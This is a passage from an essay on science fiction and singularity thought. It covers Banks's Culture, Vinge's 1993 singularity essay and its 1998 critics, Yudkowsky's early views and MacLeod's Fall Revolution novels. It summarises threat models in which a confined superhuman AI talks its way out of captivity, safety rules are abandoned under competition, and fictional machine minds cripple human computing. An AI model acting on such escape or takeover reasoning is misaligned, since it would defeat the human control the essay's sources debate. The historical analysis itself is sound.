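The reply works for making music or climbing mountains, where doing the thing yourself is most of the point, but it doesn't work for Contact, because someone in a famine wants food and doesn't care who brings it. If a Mind could bring it sooner, sending a human so that they can feel useful is unkind to the hungry. Yet the narrator of *Consider Phlebas* calls good works the "sole justification" for the Culture's pleasant life. Yudkowsky objects that a life worth living needs no such justification, and asks what the Culture will do when it runs out of people to rescue.

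This argument is strong against the justification but weaker against the way of life itself. Contact is a very small part of the Culture, and most people never work for it. They spend their time on friends, games, art, study and travel, much as retired people do on Earth, and few of us think a happy retirement needs to be justified.

### Good works without permission

The Culture's interventions raise a harder problem, because the people they affect haven't agreed to them. In *The Player of Games*, Contact persuades Gurgeh to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that uses an enormously complicated game to choose its rulers and policies. He beats the Emperor and the empire collapses. He learns only afterwards that the Culture had intended this.

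Contact can also bribe tyrants with youth. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), it has given a ruler, the Ethnarch Kerian, its life-extending treatment in return for an end to his killings. He takes the treatment but keeps the death trains running. Cheradenine Zakalwe, a mercenary who has worked for Special Circumstances, kills him without the Culture's approval. But Zakalwe has also been selling the treatment himself, and five elderly autocrats on another planet are getting younger. Giving tyrants extra centuries of life may be very bad for everybody else, even if it sounds more humane than killing them.

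Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, but says the Culture does it with charm. He argues that the Culture reproduces through Contact. Banks denied that the Culture was an empire, arguing that empires conquer people to exploit them and the Culture takes nothing. In his essay, he adds that Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature Cultures.

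That answers the charge of greed, but the Culture could still be biased. Tsoldrin Beychae, a retired politician in *Use of Weapons*, suspects that the Culture wants every civilisation to be run by its machines, and remarks, "Fewer people want that." Special Circumstances does work against movements that deny rights to artificial minds. It may be right to, but artificial minds help make that decision and have an interest in the outcome.

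Jacobs compares Special Circumstances to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", whose misery in a locked room sustains a whole city's happiness. He concludes that "Utopia requires enemies." The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the citizens of Omelas keep the child miserable to preserve their own comfort. Most of the people Contact tries to help were suffering before it arrived, and life on the Orbitals would be just as comfortable without that suffering. When an intervention goes wrong, as on Chel, it harms the people it was meant to help.

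The Chelgrians also had no say in the Culture's secret plan for their caste system, although it greatly affected them. Within the Culture, by contrast, everyone affected by a decision can vote on it, even if it is about cable cars. Secrecy has a practical defence, since an open attempt to remake a society might look like an invasion and start a war. But it means only the Culture can judge whether the plan is worth the risk.

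Leaving people alone can also mean keeping secrets from them. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the entire Gzilt civilisation is about to Sublime when Culture ships discover that its holy book, which has shaped its whole history, was an alien experiment. The ships decide not to tell the Gzilt, who Sublime without knowing.

Sma, who recruits Zakalwe in *Use of Weapons*, admits that there is no certainty in the work of Special Circumstances. When he says that her defence of it might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour, she agrees that it may be one. Banks was more confident, saying that the Culture could prove statistically that interfering was the right thing to do.

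In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks has the Culture try to prove that its war with the Idirans was justified. The war killed 851.4 billion people, according to the figure Heath quotes. Perosteck Balveda, the Culture agent who opposes Horza, goes into Storage afterwards and asks to be woken only when the Culture can show that the Idirans would probably have killed more people if nobody had fought them. Several million others leave the same instruction. The Culture takes more than four centuries to reach that point, which implies that the war prevented roughly two billion deaths a year. The proof depends on the Culture's own estimate of what would have happened without the war. Balveda is woken and told that the war was justified, and she chooses to die a few months later.

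## Vinge's 1993 essay and its first readers

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for *Omni*, an American magazine that mixed popular science with fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he wrote an essay predicting when the singularity would happen, and people who had never tried to write a superhuman character began to argue about the idea.

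### A writer's problem becomes a forecast

In the *Omni* column, Vinge claimed that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He believed that this prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. *The Peace War*, which he published the following year, includes a catastrophe that serves this purpose.

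The two claims need different kinds of support. The difficulty Campbell pointed out would remain even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. Whether and when anyone will build one is an engineering question, which Vinge took up in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* helped his paper reach a wider public. A shorter version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993), came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*. The magazine's guest editor had invited Vinge to set down his current views, and explained that the idea had "haunted me since I first read of it" in the novel.

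### Four routes and a date

In the 1993 essay, Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network wakes up, together with the people who use it.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

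The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge took the trend from Moravec's *Mind Children* and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast is still open in December 2026, with four years left. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published the same month, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

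Vinge's dates depended on a guess about the brain's computing power. He reports that participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines disagreed about how far computers were from matching it. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, it closes a gap of a thousand in fifteen years and a gap of ten billion in fifty. Hardware would then match the brain in 2007 on the first minority's view and in 2042 on the second's, and the later date is well outside Vinge's range. Either way, the software would still have to be written.

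Vinge also described what would happen if the pessimists were right and the Singularity never came. Hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of better chips. People would have very powerful machines, but the machines would never become conscious. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

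### The runaway and the wall

Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up progress. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can ask "what if?" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of us as we are of the animals. They could also design still better minds, probably taking less time with each generation.

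I. J. Good had set out the second half of this argument in 1965, and Vinge quotes him at length. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had left out the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected the machine's arrival to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might protest that all their earlier models had been catatonic and they had only been tweaking some parameters.

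Vinge wrote that the science fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do were perhaps the first to feel the concrete effects. They faced "an opaque wall across the future", where even their most careful extrapolations ended.

This vividly describes what it was like to write such fiction in the 1980s, but it doesn't support the forecast. Writers met the wall only if they already assumed that machines would overtake people within a few decades. A novelist who expected slower progress could keep writing about interstellar empires. Some people found the idea funny. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described belief in the singularity as an illness whose victims talked excitedly about how pointless it was to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

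### Locks, rules and better humans

Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could confine them, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thought much faster than its captors would surely talk its way out. He was equally doubtful about rules like Asimov's, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competitors would choose the dangerous kind. He thought laws against building superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

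Vinge's argument depends heavily on competition. A rule may reduce a machine's ability very little, though Vinge doesn't estimate how much, and a buyer may well prefer a slightly less capable machine that won't ruin him. The argument is strongest for armies, which have often accepted frightening weapons because they feared an enemy would. General Pederson had already reasoned this way in "Bookworm, Run!".

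Vinge found Asimov's dream attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time to itself. The universe would be full of benevolent gods, though Vinge added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. This sounds much like the Culture, and like Yudkowsky's later complaint about it, but Vinge doesn't mention Banks.

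Vinge had more hope for intelligence amplification. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving one should be easier than making one from nothing. Most of his suggestions were modest. Tournaments could admit teams of a human and a chess program, artists could work with graphics software, and office networks could help a group think better than its members. He thought people greatly underestimated the internet, which might produce the singularity before anything else did. He also discussed wiring computers to the brain, where even a hundred bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. Much faster links might have to grow along with the brain, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

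Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove a clearly safer route, but admitted that it hadn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and he worried that they would carry humanity's violent history with them. He recommended amplification only because it might give people more options.

Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. Superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves. He doubted that ideas of good and evil made for separate, unchanging people would still apply to them. Much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, might still survive.

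### Ten stories among thirty-two sources

Vinge's essay has thirty-two numbered sources, and ten of them are fiction. (The last is a work of his own, still "to appear", which he doesn't name.)

| Story | What Vinge uses it for |
|---|---|
| Olaf Stapledon, *Star Maker* (1937) | Writers could once put such minds millions of years away |
| Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" (1942) | Building rules into a machine's mind |
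| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" (1962) | The old dream of linking brains to computers |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1965) | Laws against thinking machines |
| Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Growing awareness of what was coming |
| Vernor Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) | The same awareness, and brain links again |
| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) | A mind that never grows can't live for ever |
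| Vernor Vinge, "True Names" (1981) | A human-level mind on weak hardware, which would have to be slow |
| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" (1983) | The awareness again, and enormous changes within hours |
| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* (1987) | A network that wakes up along with humanity, seen as a nightmare |

Vinge doesn't use any of the ten stories to support his forecast. He relies on Moravec's hardware figures for the forecast and on Good for the runaway. He cites some of the stories to show that others had foreseen the singularity, and others to illustrate a possibility briefly. Bear's story comes closest to serving as evidence, since Vinge cites it while claiming that the change might be extremely fast. But a story can't show how fast anything would really happen, and Vinge says only that Bear "paints a picture" of it.

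The shorter version, *Technological Singularity*, drops all ten citations of fiction but keeps Good, Moravec and Drexler, and its argument is just as strong. Fiction could still have mattered to Vinge. He told other readers that he had run into the problem while writing a story, but he left Campbell's letter out of a paper for engineers. An author lists the sources he thinks will persuade his audience, and these may have little to do with how he came to believe his argument.

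### Thirteen replies

By 1998 many people were discussing the singularity, but their conversations tended to wander. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to get people to examine Vinge's version closely. He invited thirty-four people to comment on it, and thirteen did, counting Hanson. Three of them wrote science fiction: Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. The others were Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Vinge answered each of them. A two-week public discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes for technology.

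Hanson had also invited seven people whose work Vinge had cited, including Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky, but none of them sent a comment. The people who did were mostly friendly to the idea. Vinge noticed that, as a result, they mostly accepted that people could build a machine with human intelligence and disputed what would happen next, whereas critics elsewhere usually doubted that anyone could build one.

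Hanson mainly objected to the idea of runaway self-improvement. He thought people pictured an engineer who keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter, with each improvement just as hard as the one before. If the first improvement takes a month, the second takes slightly less because the engineer is now 1 per cent quicker, and so on. The engineer would then make infinitely many improvements in 101 months, or about eight and a half years.

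But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, the two effects cancel. Every step takes a month, and intelligence doubles about every six years without exploding. If each step is 2 per cent harder, progress slows. Hanson thought that increasing difficulty was the normal case, because people make the easy improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips had not improved at an accelerating rate, because designing them had become harder too.

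This is the most useful objection in the discussion because it replaces a dispute about whether progress "feeds on itself" with one about two rates, though it doesn't settle which rate is higher. Hanson's examples come from people, whose brains stayed much the same while their tools improved. A mind that could redesign itself might find easy improvements that nobody has been able to try. Hanson also made his own forecast, based on economic growth since 10,000 BC. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) distinguishes a slow mode of growth, in which human impatience limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a move to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

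More, a philosopher, asked why machines with human-level intelligence should quickly produce anything greater. The world already had billions of minds at that level, and its cognitive scientists hadn't produced a greater one. Very fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He expected a surge instead of a singularity. Chislenko used insects to make Vinge's point about the dog. If programmers could model a small insect's intelligence now, a million times more computing power would give them only a lot of very fast insects unless they also found better ways to design minds. Benford doubted that the rest of humanity would be swept along, because nothing works perfectly and a small group that shot ahead would still need power, supplies and protection from the people it had antagonized.

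### Is it unknowable?

The other target was Vinge's remark to Wired that "things are completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Hanson thought this idea had stopped intelligent people from thinking any further, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. He also rejected the comparison with goldfish. A goldfish can't understand us because it can't understand anything abstract, whereas people can, and they already know a fair amount about how different kinds of minds might work. Sullivan went further and took nearly the same view as Egan, that a person with enough time and memory could follow anything a greater mind could think.

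Nielsen, a physicist, observed that prediction rarely means certainty. People could still judge some futures more likely than others and rule out any that broke the laws of physics. For example, even the cleverest mind probably could not send messages faster than light.

Bostrom's reply matters most for the later theory. He argued that people could predict much about a superintelligence if they knew its values, since it could make the world fit them. Barring a serious mistake, it would have its creators' values. Intelligence alone would not make it rebel and take up a worthier purpose, and it would not want to change its most basic goals. He thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was plausible, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one.

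Bostrom sets out the main ingredients of the orthogonality thesis and of his argument about fixed values here, fourteen years before *The Superintelligent Will*. He used them to answer a claim by Vinge, a science fiction writer, which is firm evidence that he was thinking about Vinge's singularity when he wrote them down. It doesn't show that he got them from Vinge, whose position he was attacking.

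### Vinge gives some ground

In his reply, Vinge reduced the singularity to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had never meant that anything would become infinite.

This is much milder than "completely unknowable", and harder to object to. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he said that a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. On this view, a superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but served by an extraordinarily good intuition that unconsciously combined vast amounts of information. We could imagine being such a creature, since most of what our own minds do is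 hidden from us too, and it would be a much easier character to write.

Vinge conceded less about speed. He still expected the change to be very fast, but he hoped to be wrong, because a slow change would be far safer. The worst case he could think of was a fast change during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. In the final hours, both would take enormous risks. He called this "a grim little story", and its premise is very close to that of his first story.

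He also tried to imagine an essay written in 2050 explaining why the singularity was obviously never going to happen. He thought the most likely reason was a rule he jokingly named Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of ability, so a computer a million times more powerful would be only twenty steps better.

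He suggested finding out by watching how people built large systems. If they kept designing them line by line, he would bet on Murphy. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as something like animals. This was one of the better predictions in the exchange, since neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming in detail, began to take over AI research in about 2012.

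Vinge had first used the Zones of Thought to keep superhuman minds out of his stories, but by this time he was using them to compare futures. He told Hanson that they gave him a "playing field" for trying out different possibilities. The Slow Zone, for example, was his picture of a world in which the singularity never comes. Progress there runs out within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the era of failed dreams.

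In a posting on 7 September, Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable" and turned to the claims about timing. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to examine, but nine days later he gave up, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds. This was a fair complaint about the two statements, which don't cover speed. Vinge's replies on speed were conjectures, and he said himself that they weren't all consistent with one another. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints the exchange in *The Transhumanist Reader* and names eight of the thirteen commentators as authors.

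### Page 47

Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, was by far the most committed of the thirteen. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that as a boy he had wanted to upload himself, walk through the worlds of his favourite books and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and read, in the second paragraph of page 47, that superhuman intelligence would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He soon published an essay on the singularity, but by 1998 he had decided that large parts of it were wrong.

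Yudkowsky's account is unusually good evidence of influence. He names the book, the page and the sentence, and by 2001 he was working at an organisation called the Singularity Institute. But the sentence comes from Vinge's non-fiction commentary on his own stories, and it repeats the *Omni* column almost word for word. The library had the book because of its fiction, which is probably also why the teenage Yudkowsky picked it up, but the commentary printed between the stories changed his plans.

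The stories did influence his vocabulary. In the same posting he called superhuman minds "Powers", Vinge's name for them in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He didn't adopt Vinge's view of them, since he was still sure in 1998 that they would be ethical. He was no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, and he was prepared to accept it if they did. He declared in his comment for Hanson that his first loyalty was to the singularity and not to humanity.

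Vinge replied that he felt great emotional resonance with this, and that the feeling was a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. Yudkowsky probably didn't think the warning applied to him, because he didn't regard the singularity as anyone's doctrine. In an email a few days after his first posting, he said that Vinge had merely noticed the singularity rather than invented it.

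### A reading list and an unfinished story

Three years later Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to build a machine that would be good to people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a technical work of nearly three hundred pages, ends with a list of recommended reading that includes ten works of fiction by eight authors. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* comes first, "especially noteworthy for the first seven pages", which describe the opening of the archive and the birth of the Blight. Next are two novels by Egan. Yudkowsky recommends *Diaspora* chiefly as a cure for future shock and notes that no superhumans appear in it. He recommends *Quarantine* because it deals fairly with people whose brains have been altered to make them loyal. The rest are by Jack Chalker, Greg Bear, Terry Pratchett, James Hogan, Stanisław Lem and Astro Teller.

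Yudkowsky's list omits Niven, Banks and MacLeod. He may have read them anyway, because he offered the list as a set of useful plots and not as a record of his influences, but the list is no evidence that protectors or Minds shaped his theory. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that was friendly by nature instead of one held back by rules, and warned that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Banks had designed the Minds on much the same principle. Either man could have reached it by seeing what was wrong with Asimov's Laws, which Yudkowsky discusses repeatedly.

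He was also suspicious of fiction as a guide to real machines. He thought stories of AIs as enemies, allies or comrades reflected the social instincts of the people who told them. He called *The Matrix* an excellent film whose AIs were not cognitively realistic. He preferred the longer cut of *Terminator 2* because it better explains how the robot becomes more human, with scenes in which a boy switches on its ability to learn and tells it to behave more like a human. In the shorter cut, the robot seems to become human just by being around people.

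Yet he traced his most important change of mind to a story he was writing. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls this an embarrassing confession. In the story, a physical effect guaranteed a certain outcome, and therefore whatever had to happen first. If the effect guaranteed that a letter would arrive on Friday, for example, somebody would have to post it earlier in the week, even though the effect had no mind and wanted nothing.

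Yudkowsky had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the story gave him a third case. He decided that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. Words like "goal" had led him to imagine a person, who might grow wise enough to drop a foolish goal. Once he pictured a mechanism that steers towards whatever outcome it is set for, he saw no reason why a very powerful one should steer towards anything good. He had been unsure whether a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. Now he thought it could, and he realised that the design he had favoured in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose.

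In this case, a story rather than a published novel changed an influential theory of minds. The story helped because Yudkowsky could follow a strange assumption to its conclusion without defending it, much as Vinge had done with an amplified chimpanzee. It wasn't the only cause, since a reader named Emil Gilliam had already told him that his plans for AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky says he isn't certain of the order of these events, or even the year.

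## MacLeod's Fall Revolution novels and the politics of the singularity, 1995 to 2005

In his four Fall Revolution novels, Ken MacLeod explores what happens to everyone else if some people become superhuman, and who gets to decide. Vinge hardly touched on these questions in his essay.

MacLeod came to the singularity through politics. He had old comrades in the International Marxist Group, a British Trotskyist organisation, and as the Soviet bloc fell apart he was also reading free-market anarchists such as David Friedman and Murray Rothbard. In an introduction for American readers of *The Star Fraction* (MacLeod, 2008), he asks, "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?" The first idea came from Marx, who predicted in his theory of history that capitalism would break down. The second came from the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners couldn't replace capitalism,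 because without private property there are no prices, and without prices nobody can tell a worthwhile project from a waste. MacLeod saw no reason why both couldn't be true.

Farrell's *Rationalism and the True Knowledge* (2015) quotes another line from the same introduction: "History is the trade secret of science fiction". Superhuman minds therefore appear in these novels during an argument about property and planning, which continues after they arrive.

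### A mind in the financial software

*The Star Fraction* (1995) is set around the middle of the twenty-first century in a Britain broken up into small armed states. A joint American and United Nations power, the US/UN, lets them fight one another but forbids certain kinds of research, including some work on artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification. It keeps the exact list secret and kills people who break the rules. When the biologist Janis Taine's work on memory drugs comes too close to the forbidden research, US/UN agents order her to stop. She hires a Trotskyist mercenary, Moh Kohn, to protect her.

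Meanwhile, a program called the Black Plan is preparing a revolution against the US/UN. It began as financial software, and by the end of the book it has evolved into an intelligent being that nobody designed. In *Digital Evolution*, MacLeod (2009) credits the idea to the writers William Poundstone and Richard Dawkins. Some characters call the new mind the Watchmaker, which recalls Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, a book about how natural selection produces things that look designed.

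If the US/UN finds out about such a mind, it may make a "clean break", using lasers in orbit to send the planet back to the Stone Age. Vinge thought bans were useless because somebody else would always build the machine first. The US/UN avoids that problem because it has weapons above every country and can enforce its ban on everybody at once. But people depend on the network that the mind runs on, so a clean break would certainly kill a great many of them, whereas nobody knows whether the mind would kill anyone. Keeping the ban secret makes things worse, because people can't knowingly obey it or argue against it.

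*Ken MacLeod* (2000), a page of reviews of the novels, criticizes the book for never making clear whether stopping the AI would be bad. This is true, but the characters don't know either and have to take sides anyway.

### The dead go to work

*The Stone Canal* (1996) follows two friends who meet as students in Glasgow in 1975. Jonathan Wilde is a libertarian and David Reid is initially a socialist. Wilde had appeared in the first novel as a minor character in his nineties. MacLeod noticed that Wilde would have been born at about the same time as he was, so he drew on his own student diaries for the early chapters. The story continues through some eighty years of collapsing governments, then jumps to New Mars, an anarcho-capitalist colony at the far end of a wormhole.

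The workers who built the wormhole near Jupiter included stored minds of the dead, running in robot bodies as bonded labour. They are worse off than Egan's poorest Copies, because somebody else owns the hardware and expects work in return. They can't walk out as a living worker could, and their employer can switch one off, or start a second copy if the first makes trouble. In this novel, uploading is a source of very cheap labour as well as a way to escape death, which is its usual role in science fiction.

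Wilde is one of these workers. His mind survives in a robot called Jay-Dub, which eventually grows a new human body and gives it Wilde's memories up to his death. There are then two Wildes, and neither can claim to be the original. Moravec's surgeon avoided this duplication by destroying the brain as he went along.

On New Mars, the question is whether such minds are property. Reid has had a body cloned from Wilde's dead wife, Annette, and installed in it an artificial mind called Dee Model, which he uses more or less as a sex toy. She runs away, and whether Reid has lost valuable equipment or been keeping a slave depends on whether she is a person. The colonists mistrust artificial minds in general, so it suits them to regard her as a machine.

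They have some reason for the mistrust. A group called the Outwarders had uploaded themselves and become the fast folk, minds that live and change far faster than humans. They worked out how to open the wormhole, then lost themselves in worlds they had made. Reid's party escaped through it to New Mars with some of the fast folk in storage, and the settlers don't dare wake them. Near the end of the book, a speaker promises that "The day will come when we control the Singularity", as people learned to control fire, lightning and nuclear power. The speech is stirring, but the fast folk could try to work out what their keepers were planning, which fire, lightning and nuclear power can't do.

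### Ganymede in pieces

In *The Cassini Division* (1998), the fast folk took Jupiter's moon Ganymede apart, launched an interstellar probe that broke every known law of physics, and settled in Jupiter's atmosphere before they sank into their simulations. They also harmed the people they left behind by filling the solar system with radio signals carrying viruses, which shut down nearly all the electronic computers on Earth and damaged the minds of some people who were listening. Allbery (2023) notes in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* that plague, politics and religious fanaticism also contributed to the collapse that followed.

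By 2303, thirty billion people live in the Solar Union, a socialist society without a state. Their computers are mechanical, with moving parts a few nanometres across, because the viruses can infect any ordinary digital machine. The Union's engineers use nanotechnology to keep superhuman minds out, whereas in the standard story a superhuman mind invents it.

The Cassini Division is the Union's elite military force. From bases around Jupiter, it destroys anything that rises out of the planet's atmosphere. Allbery can't think of another novel in which a very fast singularity takes place and unmodified humans then fight it to a standstill. He thinks the premise works because MacLeod sees no reason why superhuman minds should be united, or free from sudden collapses that humans can exploit. Their speed may even be a handicap, because a community that lives through a thousand years while its neighbours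 live through one has a thousand times as many chances to go wrong.

The stalemate is vulnerable because the New Martians still have their stored fast folk and use electronic computers, and they may not understand the danger. Ellen May Ngwethu, one of the Division's leaders and the novel's narrator, was born early in the twenty-first century and lived through the collapse. She sets out to find a way through the wormhole and to prepare an attack on Jupiter before whatever lives there fully wakes.

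### What the labourers read

Ellen explains her society's philosophy, the True Knowledge, in the fifth chapter. Its founders were Japanese and Korean bonded labourers in a camp whose owners had banned twentieth-century thought as decadent or subversive, so the library contained only old copies of writers such as Darwin, Marx, Nietzsche, Herbert Spencer and the German egoist Max Stirner. The labourers took these books for the most advanced modern thinking, added their own bitter experience, and built a socialism based on the lowest possible opinion of human nature.

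Shalizi (2015), in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*, quotes the passage in full. According to the passage, life survives by breaking down other matter and other life, so all life is aggression. Nothing matters "except what matters to you", and you are free to do anything in your power. On this view, you should fight people whose interests conflict with yours, and join those whose interests match yours against everyone else.

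The labourers concluded from this doctrine that they should unite, though it sounds like a creed for gangsters. One labourer is weak, and so is one camp guard without an employer behind him. A united working class is stronger than anything else in a capitalist society, so anyone who lacks power and wants it should join the others. Shalizi calls this last step plausible but not compelling. If the workers fail to unite, the boss is still the strongest power nearby, and by the same doctrine they should obey him. Rulers who adopted it would give nothing away out of pity. Shalizi expects the privileged to be more likely to talk themselves into such a view than the poor are to reach solidarity through it.

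Allbery doesn't believe anyone could run a solar system this way. He says that most people want rules they can rely on and then forget about, and that constantly testing your power against rival groups is a sport, not a way to govern. That is a good objection to the creed as Ellen recites it, but her society seems to run mostly on habit and convention, much as many churchgoing countries have run without everyone thinking hard about their creed.

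Shalizi was more tempted by the True Knowledge. In his review of *The Cassini Division* for The Bactra Review, he decided to keep it as a fail-safe, since any kindness a person could justify even on its terms would be absolutely secure.

### The quay at South Queensferry

Readers have found many precursors to the True Knowledge. Shalizi suspected Trotsky, who argued in his essay on morals that an end justifies the means if it increases human power over nature and ends people's power over one another. Shalizi also showed how close Spinoza came to it in the seventeenth century, when he argued that a person's rights extend exactly as far as his power. The classicist Neville Morley argued for Thucydides in a blog post, and found the case quite persuasive until he heard that MacLeod had never read Thucydides.

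In *Response*, MacLeod (2015) says his own route owed little to any of these. In 1997 he had finished two novels, left his characters in an unexpected communist utopia, and didn't know what came next. A mathematician at Edinburgh University, where MacLeod also worked, introduced him to the writings of Sid Parker, a self-taught English egoist. Parker's writings led him to Dora Marsden, a feminist editor who wrote in 1914 that the world "falls to him who can take it". MacLeod thinks she essentially invented the True Knowledge. He combined her ideas with a line he remembered from Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, in which a teacher tells his class that voting is force. He put the ideas together while pacing along the quay at South Queensferry, near Edinburgh.

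MacLeod wanted the argument for a surprisingly mild purpose, to justify voting for moderate social democracy without appealing to anyone's conscience. If the vote is a weapon, an egoist with little money would be silly not to use it. The argument does resemble ideas in Spinoza and Thucydides, but the resemblances turned out to be no guide to what he had been reading.

### Why Ellen wants to strike first

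The same doctrine leads Ellen to propose killing an entire civilisation. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. "Good" means good for us, and we owe nothing to beings whose interests conflict with ours.
2. The fast folk are, or soon will be, so powerful that we could deal with them only on terms they chose.
3. We have no experience of such beings, so any belief that they are kind is wishful thinking.
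4. We can destroy them now and may not be able to later.
5. They aren't people anyway, so destroying them isn't murder.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps. *Ken MacLeod* compares the situation to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where the people already living there soon had very little say in what happened. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, stresses that the Division can't understand its enemy's goals. It therefore can't use the method Bostrom suggested, which is to predict the fast folk's behavior from their values. The original Outwarders were human and had an alarming record, but they have since gone through untold generations of rapid change. Their old crimes, and any friendly intentions they may once have had, are therefore poor evidence about the minds in Jupiter now.

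The fifth step is Ellen's denial that uploads are conscious. She regards the minds in Jupiter as only simulations, and holds that a recording of a mind is neither the same person nor a human being. A copy could be a conscious new person, so her doubt that it is the same person, which many people would share, doesn't support her denial that it is conscious.

MacLeod had been thinking about a related argument since *The Star Fraction*. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers notes in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word of them, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. MacLeod wondered whether this argument was connected to Mises's case against planning. A television series had shown him the Soviet planning office as another such room, where clerks processed incoming paper by rule and sent paper out, with no necessary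 connection to the real world. He has never claimed to know whether the comparison is sound.

If there is, it's awkward for Ellen, because she agrees with Searle about uploads and lives in a planned society. She could reply that a plan only needs to work, and that Searle's room still gives good answers. But a weapon only needs to work too, and a fast mind could wipe out the Solar Union whether or not it was conscious. So denying that these minds are conscious makes the attack easier to live with, but doesn't show that it's necessary. Her argument starts from the True Knowledge, which would let her kill conscious enemies too, so she shouldn't even need the denial. She keeps insisting on it anyway, which suggests that murder bothers her more than it should under her philosophy.

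### Who is "us"?

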